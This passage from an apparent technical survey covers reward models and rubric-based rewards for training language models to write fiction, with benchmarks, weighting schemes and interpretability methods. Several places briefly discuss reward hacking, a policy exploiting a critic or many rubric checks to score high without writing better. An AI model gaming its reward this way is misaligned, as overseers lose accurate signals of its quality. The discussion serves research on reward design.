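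A later comparison suggests that expert tests and popular votes may measure different things. Fein and colleagues ran their best reward model, trained on Reddit votes, on 144 pairs from a benchmark based on *Art or Artifice?* It agreed with the benchmark's preference on 68 of them (47%), which is indistinguishable from chance in a sample this small. The experts may have valued qualities that Reddit voters did not. The model may also have struggled because it had learned from human stories, while much of the text in these benchmarks came from language models.

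The second explanation has some support. Fein and colleagues used the same reward model to rank 64 model-written stories for each of 40 prompts, then showed the highest- and lowest-ranked stories to 46 crowd workers. The workers preferred the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The best and worst of 64 stories should be fairly easy to tell apart, so this is a weak result for a model that reached 78% on human-written pairs.

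### Reward models trained on story preferences

LitBench uses Reddit votes, which record overall judgements, so it can test whether explicit reasons help a model predict them. On the 2,480 test pairs, the best general-purpose LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, five percentage points less often than the best trained reward models. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts for these judges. One listed imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight, another gave no criteria, and others told the judge to predict Reddit votes. The researchers kept the most accurate prompt for each family of models, so it is unclear from the 73% figure whether listing the criteria helped.

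Fein and colleagues also trained a reward model to write out its reasons before choosing, using explanations from GPT-4.1 as examples. Its accuracy was 72%, compared with 78% for models that chose without explaining. They conclude that written reasoning adds noise to judgements of stories. But models that reasoned first did better on WritingPreferenceBench, the dataset from *Beyond Correctness*. Training on GPT-4.1's explanations may partly account for the difference, since a small model can learn to write a plausible reason for a choice without learning why readers made it.

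Xia and colleagues built StoryRMB, a benchmark of 1,133 sets of four stories, in which a reward model has to pick the best story in each set. To label the sets, four language models scored every story on each of the five fixed criteria and overall. When the models' overall rankings broadly agreed, a majority vote decided the winner and people verified it. When the models disagreed strongly, people ranked the stories themselves.

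The best existing model, GPT-4o, chose correctly in 66.3% of sets, compared with 25% for guessing. A reward model that Chakrabarty and colleagues had trained on expert edits scored 24.0%, so training on edits to drafts apparently does not teach a model to predict which of four complete stories people will pick. Xia and colleagues trained their own reward model on about 100,000 story pairs, and it scored 75.0%.

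That model also did well in a test based on human rankings. Annotators ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and each reward model picked one. The new model's choice ranked higher than those of five existing reward models in 68% to 75% of cases. This is better evidence than the benchmark score, because language models had no part in the labels.

Existing reward models did noticeably worse on StoryRMB when the winning story was by a person and the others were by language models. Xia and colleagues infer that these models favour machine-written stories, which would be a serious problem for anyone using them to train a model to write fiction. Their own model did better on these sets. Some of that improvement may come from its training data, which includes about 30,000 pairs of a human story and a rewrite that a language model deliberately made worse. A reward model could score well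 on such pairs by learning to recognise human prose.

The researchers also tried to identify why each winner in StoryRMB won. They compared the winner's score on each criterion with the losers' average. If a story scored 9 for creativity against an average of 5, and led by only a point or two on the other criteria, they filed the set under creativity. The largest group was creativity, with 292 sets, and the smallest was relevance, with 136. Existing reward models were generally most accurate on the fluency sets.

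This procedure assigns every set to one of the five criteria, with further rules to settle ties. A story that won because it was funny would still be counted under creativity or characterisation, so a developer cannot tell from the counts whether the five criteria are enough. To find out, the developer would have to measure how often the five scores together fail to predict the overall choice, preferably using scores and choices given by people.

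### Criteria made for each prompt

Writer-R1 (March 2026) is a training method that gives each prompt its own rubric. A language model, Qwen3-32B, writes the rubric from the prompt alone in three steps. It first proposes 15 to 20 qualities to assess, at least half of them specific to the request. It then merges or removes qualities until five to eight remain. Finally, it describes several levels of performance for each remaining quality, from clear failure to full success.

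Zhao and colleagues give the policy the rubric along with the request. The policy first learns from examples that scored well on the rubric, then trains on the rubric's scores. After training, a smaller model writes the rubric for each new request, so the user supplies only the request.

The main comparison was with rubrics that the same model wrote in a single call. Zhao and colleagues tested the trained policies on WritingBench, which has 1,000 writing tasks in six subject areas, and scored their writing with the benchmark's own critic model. The table gives scores for a four-billion-parameter policy, both overall and in literature and art, the area closest to fiction.

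| Training | Overall | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Examples without rubrics | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| Examples with single-call rubrics | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| Examples with three-step rubrics | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| Single-call rubrics, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Three-step rubrics, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.84 |

When the model was trained on examples alone, rubrics written in a single call were no better than no rubric. This fits the poor JudgeBench result for rubrics written from the prompt alone, although that experiment measured judging and this one measured writing. Zhao and colleagues' rubrics were also written from the prompt alone, but they helped a great deal. It seems a model can write useful criteria without seeing any responses if it first lists many possible criteria and then chooses among them.

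Four experts also scored the texts without knowing which model had written each one. Their average score rose from 0.546 before training to 0.708 after it for the four-billion-parameter model, and from 0.592 to 0.741 for an eight-billion-parameter version. These gains make it unlikely that the policy had only learned to get high scores from one critic model.

However, the experts used the benchmark's criteria, and the paper has no separate overall judgement to compare with their itemised scores. The test would therefore not show when a reader preferred another text to one that met all its criteria. The paper also does not give the number of texts the experts read.

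The results for literature and art are less certain than the table suggests. Before training, the main critic and three other LLM judges all ranked it as the eight-billion-parameter model's weakest area. After training, the main critic scored it 0.88, level with the model's best areas. The other three judges scored the same texts between 0.556 and 0.708 and still ranked the area last of the six. Scores from different judges are not directly comparable, but their disagreement about the order of the areas is hard to dismiss. The general improvement in writing looks real, but the main critic may overrate the fiction.

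### Can anyone list originality in advance?

People writing criteria in advance can only describe what they can already imagine. An original story may be good because it does something nobody imagined, and then it earns no points for that under any criterion on the list. Developers can add "the story is original", but this leaves the whole judgement to whoever applies it. If developers instead name a particular surprise, such as a letter addressed to a dead man, a policy may put it in every story, and readers will soon stop finding it surprising.

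The usual reply is that people can often explain what was original about a work after reading it. Fein and colleagues describe a winning Reddit story about a tyrant queen who overcomes her opponents with absurd politeness. Hardly anyone would have put absurd politeness on a rubric beforehand, but after comparing the story with a duller one, a reader could write the criterion "the central conflict ends by a means that the opening made seem unlikely", which is general enough to apply to other stories.

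RRD relies on comparison in this way, but its eight samples come from language models. If none of the eight is original, comparing them will not show what an original response to that prompt would look like. A developer could include stories by good human writers among the samples, which would at least give the model better examples to compare.

Fein and colleagues tried a larger, automatic version of the idea. They turned each pair of LitBench stories into a list of numbers representing how the winner differed from the loser. They trained a small sparse autoencoder to rewrite that list as a few active features out of 32. A language model described each feature by comparing pairs in which the feature was active with pairs in which it was not. Finally, a linear model used the features to predict which story had won.

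Some of the features resemble criteria a writing teacher might use. Winning stories tended to show more of the protagonist's inner thoughts, comment more on their own telling, and have more dialogue with wit or dark humour. Long passages of world-building counted against a story. With all 32 features, the linear model predicted 61.2% of preferences correctly.

This is a real signal, but the best LitBench reward models reached 78%. The readable features account for about two-fifths of those models' advantage over the 50% that guessing would give. A larger set of features might narrow the gap. The remainder could include combinations of qualities that a simple sum cannot represent, and qualities that are hard to name.

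The features also show why developers should not copy the results of a comparison straight into a rubric. The largest weight that Fein and colleagues report is on sustained first-person narration, which counted against a story. Perhaps many weaker writers on the forum use the first person, or readers there have grown tired of it. A policy trained on this criterion would learn to avoid first-person narration, even though it is a good way to tell a story.

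Comparison therefore resolves part of the objection. It can add devices to the list that have worked before, including some that nobody would have thought of, but the next original story may use a device that appears in none of the comparisons. For fiction, it seems wise to also keep at least one open judgement of the whole story, even though it is harder to inspect.

### Splitting "the story is engaging"

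Suppose a developer splits a criterion for the lighthouse story in the same way. A generous judge decides that all eight samples satisfy "the story is engaging", so this criterion cannot distinguish between them. The table shows one way to split it.

| Finer criterion | What a judge could point to | Does it still need taste? |
|---|---|---|
| The opening raises a question that the story later answers | The two passages | Hardly |
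| Something stands between the keeper and what he wants | The obstacle | Hardly |
| A later event changes what the letter means | The event | A little |
| An earlier passage prepares for that event | The passage | A little |
| Most readers do not guess the event beforehand | Guesses collected from readers who stop just before it | No, but it needs several readers |
| The surprise feels earned | Nothing that would settle a dispute | Yes |
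| The prose makes the reader want to continue | Nothing that would settle a dispute | Yes |

The more checkable criteria are useful, but a dull story can satisfy them, as this one does: "The keeper wondered who had sent the letter. He asked the boatman, who was holding one just like it and refused to say. On Friday he learned that his sister had sent both, and that his own was meant for the boatman." The story raises a question and answers it, puts an obstacle in the keeper's way, and sets up a change in what the letter means. Readers might well fail to guess the ending, but few would call the story engaging.

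The developer could split the criteria further. "The surprise feels earned" might become "a clue to the surprise appears at least a page earlier" and "the clue does not give too much away". Anyone can check where the clue appears, but whether it gives too much away depends on how attentive the reader is and how much mystery they enjoy. The split makes part of the judgement easy to check and leaves a smaller criterion that still requires taste.

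Criteria of this second sort are likely to produce more disagreement. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the verdicts of two LLM judges on the research questions with 931 expert-written criteria. The judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or giving enough depth. Research reports are very different from fiction, and it is probably harder to agree on whether a surprise feels earned than on whether an analysis is critical. A developer with a limited budget for human readers could give them the criteria marked "yes" in the table and leave most of the others to an LLM judge.

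## Scoring the parts and combining them

A judge that applies a rubric to the lighthouse story returns a list of verdicts, but GRPO needs one number for each story. Developers must therefore decide how much a well-prepared surprise should make up for flat prose. This choice matters as much as the criteria do, because a criterion with near-zero weight has almost no effect on training.

### Learning the weights from preferences

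One option is to let people's choices set the weights. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, picked 13 named features of a chatbot's answer in advance, including relevance, factuality and repetitiveness. A language model scored each answer on each feature, using a separate prompt every time. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to predict which of two answers people had preferred:

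$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c \lambda_c\,\big[r_c(A) - r_c(B)\big]\Big)$$

Here $r_c$ is the score on feature $c$, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and $\lambda_c$ is its fitted weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum as the reward. Suppose the weights for fiction were 0.5 for coherence and 0.8 for originality. If story A is one standard deviation better in coherence and half a standard deviation worse in originality, its reward is higher by 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The formula gives A a 52% chance of winning, and a reader can see from the two terms that A's advantage in coherence only slightly outweighs its disadvantage in originality.

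In the main test, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers, and Claude 2 compared the pick with a random answer from the model that wrote it. On one set of chatbot conversations, the pick won 81% of the time when GPT-3.5 scored the features and 74% when a smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, scored them. With an ordinary reward model built from Flan-T5-XL, the pick won 59% of the time. On a second dataset, the two systems built on Flan-T5-XL were almost level, at 58% and 56%.

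These results date from 2023, and no people judged the answers. The ordinary reward model also learned from at most 20,000 comparisons, which favours a method that fits only about a dozen weights. With more data, the ordinary model may do better. On the LitBench stories, a weighted sum of readable features was much less accurate than the best ordinary reward models.

The fitted weights also need careful reading. With GPT-3.5, the largest weight was on "helpfulness", which is close to the overall judgement the method was supposed to break down. With Flan-T5-XL, the largest was a positive weight on "fail-to-consider-context". Good answers score high on this feature in the examples Go and colleagues print, so a high score apparently means that the answer does consider context.

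### Weights that depend on the prompt

One set of weights cannot suit every kind of story. If one user asks for a bedtime story and another for a horror story, and the policy's two stories receive the same component scores, fixed weights will give both stories the same combined score, even though the two requests call for different qualities.

| Component | Score of both stories | Weight for bedtime | Weight for horror |
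|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Suspense | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Gentleness | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | **0.45** | **0.80** |

A single compromise set of weights (0.3, 0.35 and 0.35) would give both stories a score of about 0.63. The policy would then get the same reward for frightening a child at bedtime as for frightening a reader who wanted to be scared.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that weights its scores according to the prompt (*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*). They froze an existing reward model with eight billion parameters and added 19 heads, which score attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They fitted these heads to ratings from eight datasets. Ratings carry more information than preference labels, which are the same for a pair rated 1 and 5 as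 for a pair rated 2 and 3.

A small gating network then takes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The researchers trained this network on preference pairs and left the heads unchanged.

Most of the heads turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity. Because the weights could not be negative, any weighted sum of these heads would have rewarded length too. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score:

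$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference set of chatbot answers. If the uncorrected score and the verbosity score are standardised and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between them is 0.6, then $\lambda_i$ is 0.6. With that value, a wordy story's creativity score falls from 1.0 to 0.1 if its verbosity score is 1.5, while a brief story's creativity score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 if its verbosity score is −0.5.

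The correction removes the correlation on average over the reference set, which may be very different from fiction. Some stories are long because they have more in them, and the formula subtracts just as much from these as from padded ones of the same length.

When Wang and colleagues released ArmoRM in June 2024, it scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on. A model with 340 billion parameters scored only slightly higher, at 89.3. None of RewardBench's four main categories is creative writing, and on ordinary chat ArmoRM scored 96.9, below the Bradley–Terry model's 99.4. ArmoRM's training also used additional datasets, so the heads and gating may not account for the whole gain.

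A developer can read the 19 weights for any prompt, but the network that produces them has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and outputs no explanation for them. The network also has no access to the story, so if a user asks for "a story about a clown", the weights are the same whether the policy writes a comedy or a horror story.

### Finding the components first and naming them later

Both methods so far need someone to name the components in advance. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Decomposed Reward Models, which start from unlabelled preference pairs. A language model represents each response as a long list of numbers (2,048 for the smaller model, Gemma-2B). For about 550,000 pairs, the researchers subtracted the rejected response's list from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis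 then found the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction became a head.

To find out what the heads measured, Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 on pairs labelled by category, such as humour or storytelling. One head was the most accurate on both storytelling (82.5%) and linguistic creativity (88.5%). Another was the most accurate on humour and tied for first on user-friendliness. These scores are probably too high, because some categories had little more than 80 pairs, and when 100 heads are tested on so few pairs, the top score is partly luck. They did not inspect every head by hand.

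The method then adapts to a new user by giving more weight to the heads that best predict a handful of that user's choices. With five example pairs per category, accuracy across five categories rose from 71.4% for a single trained head to 90.0%, and accuracy on storytelling rose from 66.2% to 87.1%. However, 100 randomly generated heads weighted the same way reached 84.8% overall, so most of the improvement came from fitting weights to the user's examples, and only about five points came from the choice of heads.

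The mathematical argument for these components is also weak. Luo and colleagues approximate the condition for the best preference direction $w$ as $c\,\Sigma w = 2\lambda w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences and $\lambda$ is a positive penalty. This resembles the equation that defines principal components, but its only solution is $w = 0$. The constant $c$ is negative because it comes from the slope of $1-\sigma(x)$ at zero, which is −1/4, so a nonzero $w$ would require $\Sigma$ to have a negative eigenvalue, which a covariance matrix cannot have. The researchers describe the connection as approximate, and the accuracy figures do not depend on it.

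Directions at right angles do not necessarily match qualities that people consider separate. The method chose very similar weights for storytelling, humour and linguistic creativity, with the storytelling weights correlating at about 0.87 with those for each of the other two. Luo and colleagues suggest that some of these labels may be redundant. A writer would probably still want separate scores, since a story can be very funny but badly told.

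### When one quality cannot pay for another

In a weighted sum, a gain on one quality can always make up for a loss on another, at a fixed rate. If coherence has a weight of 0.5 and prose a weight of 0.25, two extra points for prose cancel the loss of one point for coherence. The rate is the same whether the story is nearly perfect or makes no sense. A joke in a funeral scene also gets the same credit whether it improves the scene or ruins it.

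Consider two versions of the lighthouse story, with equal weights on three components.

| | Coherence | Prose | Ending | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| Version 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Version 1 has the higher average score, but a developer who thinks a terrible ending spoils a story might prefer to compare the lowest scores, where version 2 does better.

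Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, used minimums of this kind to train a chatbot on three written principles: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Language models drafted 167 questions, which the researchers grouped into 40 narrower dimensions. Of these questions, 42 are yes-or-no gates that detect serious violations. The rest ask for a grade from A to F, where A is worth 1 and F is worth −1. If a response fails any gate in a dimension, the dimension scores −1. Otherwise it gets the lowest of its grades. Each principle's score is the average over its dimensions, and the reward is

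$$r = \min\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\; \frac{s_{\text{helpful}} + s_{\text{honest}} + s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right)$$

A response with 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.8 for honesty and −0.4 for harmlessness averages 0.43 but receives a reward of −0.4. However, averaging within each principle makes the rule less strict than it looks. If a response fails a gate in one of ten applicable harmlessness dimensions and gets an A in the other nine, its harmlessness score is still 0.8. If helpfulness and honesty are both 0.5, the violation lowers the reward only from 0.67 to 0.60.

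After 100 training steps, the QA-LIGN model gave unsafe responses to 18.7% of prompts across six safety benchmarks. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, reached 34.9% after the same number of steps and 18.4% after eight times as many. On a set of stronger attacks, the rate of unsafe responses was 51.8% for QA-LIGN, 67.3% for the shorter DPO run, and 43.0% for the longer one. QA-LIGN also refused fewer harmless requests than either DPO run.

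Comparing by steps makes QA-LIGN look better than it is, because it needs many more judge calls at each step. Its policy also writes a draft and a revision, and the safety tests scored only the revision. Dineen and colleagues argue that reward hacking is unlikely because a policy would have to exploit all 167 checks at once. That claim seems too strong, because raising the score on any one dimension can raise the average, and a single judge model performs all the checks.

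The separate scores let a developer see which principle lowered a reward, although GRPO still receives only the combined number. For fiction, minimum scores suit requirements that nothing else can compensate for, such as keeping to a 50-word limit or making sure a bedtime story isn't terrifying. They suit matters of taste less well, since a minimum score for dialogue would penalise a good story in which the main character is alone throughout.

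A third option is to have a judge read the story and the item scores, then rate the whole. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies with a similar method, in which a judge read the full rubric and gave one rating. Such a judge could recognise that version 1 of the lighthouse story breaks off on purpose, or that the joke works at this funeral. But the rating doesn't have to follow from the item scores, so a developer who has checked every item still doesn't know what produced the reward. One compromise would be to keep the weighted sum and let the judge adjust it by a limited amount, with a written reason that a person can check against the story.

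### Verdicts as answers to a test

Yazdani and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of British Columbia published Rubric Response Theory in September 2026. It treats criteria like exam questions. Two students with the same number of correct answers may differ in ability if one answered harder questions, and the method applies this idea to stories that meet the same number of criteria.

Each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$, the level of quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting it. It also has a discrimination $a_j$, which controls how sharply that chance rises with quality. For a response of quality $z$, the chance of meeting the criterion is

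$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the full pattern of verdicts, combined with a prior assumption that most responses are near average. A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its wording and the prompt, and the researchers update this network as the policy changes.

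For example, three criteria might each have a discrimination of 1, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1.5. One story meets the easiest and middle criteria, and another meets the easiest and hardest. A sum with equal points gives both stories 2/3. With a standard normal prior, Rubric Response Theory gives the first about 0.43 and the second about 0.51.

In the main result, a four-billion-parameter policy trained with this reward met a modest 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria, averaged over four datasets, than one trained on the usual weighted sum. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points. Yazdani and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance could account for some of the gain. The test also measured only how many criteria the responses met, and people would not necessarily prefer responses that met more.

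The same model of difficulty may be more useful for reducing the number of criteria that need judging, because it can predict which ones will be most informative about the current responses. With only half the criteria judged, the policy's average score stayed within 0.1 points of the score from ordinary training with all of them. If each check on a novel requires an assistant to read twenty chapters, halving the number of checks would save a lot of reading.

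The method assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality, so that a better response is always more likely to meet each of them. The experiments used medical and scientific questions, which suit this assumption. A rubric for fiction might ask for both spare prose and a richly described setting, and a story that does one very well may be less likely to do the other. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a version of the method that allows for several qualities could handle such trade-offs.

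### Why correlated criteria add little

Shen and colleagues, who introduced Recursive Rubric Decomposition, derive a bound that shows when a longer rubric gives a more reliable total.

Suppose one of two stories is better, and each criterion gives a verdict of +1 for the first story or −1 for the second. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, also +1 or −1. The verdict of criterion $k$ equals $\mu_k Y$ on average, where $\mu_k is the criterion's edge. An edge of 0.3 means the criterion picks the better story 65% of the time. The difference between its verdict and $0.3Y$ is noise, with variance $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$.

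A weighted sum of the verdicts points towards the right answer by $w\cdot\mu$ on average, and its noise has variance $w^\top\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the criteria's noise. The total is wrong only when the noise $N$ outweighs the average signal. Write $a = w\cdot\mu$ and $v = w^\top\Sigma w$. If the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, then for any $t > 0$

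$$P(N \le -a) \;\le\; e^{-ta}\,E\big[e^{-tN}\big] \;\le\; e^{\,t^2v/2 - ta}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = a/v$, which gives

$$P(\text{error}) \le e^{-X/2}, \qquad X = \frac{(w\cdot\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}$$

With $m$ criteria that have equal weights, the same edge $\mu$, the same noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the same correlation $\rho$ between every two criteria's noise, this becomes

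$$X = \frac{m\,\mu^2}{\sigma^2\,[\,1+(m-1)\rho\,]}$$

The table uses an edge of 0.3 and a noise variance of 0.91.

| Number of criteria | X if independent | Error bound | X if correlation is 0.3 | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 1.98 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 9.89 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

Adding independent criteria keeps improving the total, but the gain from adding correlated ones soon levels off, because $X$ approaches $\mu^2/(\sigma^2\rho)$, about 0.33 here, as $m$ grows. Twenty criteria with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to only three independent ones, and adding more could not raise that number above about 3.3.

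The bound overstates the actual error. If the combined noise is roughly normal, 20 independent criteria would pick the wrong story about 8% of the time and 20 correlated ones about 29%. A single criterion is wrong 35% of the time, so adding 19 correlated criteria reduces the error by only about 6 percentage points.

When one LLM judge scores a story on every criterion, the noise in its scores is likely to be correlated. Polished sentences that lead the judge to overrate the plot may also lead it to overrate the characters and the ending. The verbosity bias across ArmoRM's heads is another shared error, and subtracting it should make the remaining errors less correlated.

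The best weights would be proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but nobody can calculate the edges without labels that say which responses are better. Shen and colleagues instead use whitened weights:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

This amounts to converting the criteria into uncorrelated combinations with equal variance and weighting those combinations equally. If all the criteria have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, each criterion gets the same weight and the ceiling does not change.

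Whitening helps when some criteria overlap more than others. Suppose a developer adds a 21st criterion to the 20 correlated ones, based on whether human readers guessed the twist. It has the same edge and variance as the others, but its errors are independent of the judge's. With equal weights, $X$ rises from 0.30 to 0.32. Whitening gives each of the older criteria about 0.39 times the weight of the new one, and $X$ rises to 0.36, which is more than any number of criteria of the original kind could reach.

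In Shen and colleagues' experiments, whitened weights did slightly better than weights chosen by a language model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the advantage was 0.9 percentage points on JudgeBench, or about three pairs, and 1.1 points on PPE. When the researchers used the rubrics to train two policies, whitened weights did best on BiGGen Bench, and weights chosen by a language model did slightly worse than equal weights.

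Whitened weights also depend on a good estimate of $\Sigma$. The bound requires the covariance of the criteria's errors, but without labels a developer can measure only how often the criteria's verdicts agree. Two criteria that agree because both are right therefore lose weight along with two that share a mistake. Eight sample stories are also too few to estimate the correlations among 20 criteria in a rubric written for a single prompt.

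## Finding the parts of a reward model that is already trained

Rubrics, gated heads and fitted weights all give a developer a list of components to inspect, but the LitBench reward model gives its users only a score for each story. To learn what the model rewards, researchers either examine its internal calculations or study the responses it scores highly.

### Splitting a score across the layers

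A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. Every layer reads these lists and adds to them in two steps. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes the result. At the last token of the response, the head of a single-score reward model multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the products. This is a dot product:

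$$r = w\cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the final list, $w$ holds the head's weights and $b$ is a constant. Because $h$ is the sum of the starting list $e$ and everything the layers added, the score splits into one term per sublayer:

$$r = w\cdot e + \sum_{\ell}\big(w\cdot a_\ell + w\cdot m_\ell\big) + b$$

where $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the attention sublayer and the MLP in layer $\ell$ added. In a model with only two numbers per token, the head's weights might be 2 and −1. If the early layers leave the list (0.5, 0.4) and the later layers add (0.3, −0.2), the final list is (0.8, 0.2). With $b$ at zero the score is 1.4, of which the early layers contributed 0.6 and the later ones 0.8.

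Most models also rescale the final list before passing it to the head. Llama models divide the whole list by one number that depends on the text, so dividing every term by that number keeps the split exact.

Splitting a score in this way without changing the model is called attribution. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a single-author preprint from April, introduced a software library that does this for reward models. Nadaf applied it to ArmoRM and to a single-score model from the company Skywork, both with 32 layers. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 preference pairs, whether the pairs tested helpfulness, safety or correctness. In the Skywork model, the ten largest contributors were nearly the same for every quality.

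This shows a developer where the model adds most of the score, but not what in the story it is scoring. A person can't check a statement like "The last MLP contributed 5.6 points" against a story.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual numbers in a model's internal state rarely have a clear meaning either. A sparse autoencoder tries to fix this by rewriting the state as a few active features out of many. In the version most relevant here, an encoder turns the state $x$ into a much longer list $z$ and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. A decoder then tries to rebuild the state from them:

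$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - c)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + c$$

where $c$ is a learned offset. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Since only a few features may be active at once, the hope is that each will come to stand for one recognisable thing.

If a developer trains an autoencoder on the state that the head reads, the dot product gives every feature a weight in the reward. Let $d_i$ be the list of numbers that the decoder adds when feature $i$ has an activity of 1. The reward is then approximately

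$$r \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + w\cdot c + b$$

The result is approximate because the decoder never rebuilds the state perfectly, and the head's output also depends on whatever the decoder left out. Nadaf's library can do this calculation, but the preprint lists the experiment as still to be run.

The table uses three invented features to show how such a sum would work for the two openings of the lighthouse story. Opening A has a letter, postmarked Tuesday, for a man who drowned eleven years earlier. Opening B has a stormy night and a surprised keeper.

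| Feature | Weight | Activity in A | Contribution to A | Activity in B | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unexplained event | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Exact dates and numbers | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Stock phrases about weather | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| **Score** | | | **1.3** | | **−0.3** |

With a difference of 1.6, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A an 83% chance of winning. A developer who thinks the model penalizes storms too heavily could change the last weight to −0.2. This would raise B's score to 0.1 and lower A's chance to 77%. A's score would stay the same, because that feature is inactive in A.

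### Building the features into the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose score is exactly a sum of this kind. They first trained an autoencoder on the internal states of a Llama 3 model as it processed about a billion tokens of web text. They used only the states from the layer halfway through the model at the last token of each sentence, because they wanted features that reflect a passage's meaning more than its individual words.

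They then threw away all the layers above the halfway point and attached a new head directly to the features:

$$r = \sum_i z_i\, w_i$$

This sum doesn't use the decoder, so it leaves nothing out. Zhang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the remaining layers and the head on about 80,000 preference pairs, with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Unlike training ArmoRM's heads, this didn't require annotators to rate responses for separate qualities.

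The autoencoder has 16 features for every number in the state. The version based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any one response. A person could read 192 contributions to a story's score, but would probably look only at the largest.

To name the features, the researchers ran the finished model on a separate set of preference data and collected the passages that activated each one. GPT-4o read these passages, described what they had in common and rated how consistent the pattern was from 1 to 5. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "ethical considerations", and its printed examples include both advice never to ask for sensitive information by email and an ordinary closing line inviting further questions. Another feature, labelled "derogatory and offensive", has a negative weight, and one of its examples is a joke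 about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. If that feature is active whenever characters insult each other, a policy trained on the reward would learn to make villains more polite. A separate test is needed to check whether such labels are accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also took the feature most strongly associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while scores for all other responses barely changed. Changing a weight can affect only responses in which the feature is active, so the result mainly shows that this feature is seldom active in the other responses. They tested only one feature, chosen because it looked promising, and did not train a policy on the altered reward.

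The larger SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, an updated version of the benchmark used for ArmoRM. The table compares this score with some of the figures Zhang and colleagues took from the benchmark's 2025 leaderboard.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| SARM, from an 8-billion-parameter model cut to about 4 billion | 73.6 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 72.3 |
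| Skywork's single-score model, 8 billion parameters | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 66.5 |
| The same SARM design with an untrained encoder | 68.4 |

The comparison with the untrained encoder suggests that the features themselves help, since both versions have the same number of parameters. SARM's lead over Skywork's model is less convincing, because most of it comes from one of the benchmark's six categories, which tests how a model treats several equally good answers. SARM did slightly worse on factual accuracy and safety. Still, building in the features probably reduced accuracy little, if at all, though none of the six categories tests creative writing.

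Cutting the model in half also barely lowered its score. In tests with a smaller Llama model of 28 layers, features from layer 14 scored 62.5 and features from the last layer scored 62.9, though features from layer 7 scored only 36.2. Nadaf, by contrast, applied the Skywork model's head to its intermediate states and found that the gap between preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through. The two results are compatible because SARM retrains its lower layers to produce what the head uses.

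The main limitation for a developer is that SARM is a new reward model, so its features explain only its own scores. They would not explain why LitBench's reward model favours "galactic". Zhang and colleagues also warn that the features are not guaranteed to match concepts people care about, because the autoencoder learns them without guidance.

### Attribution and patching can disagree

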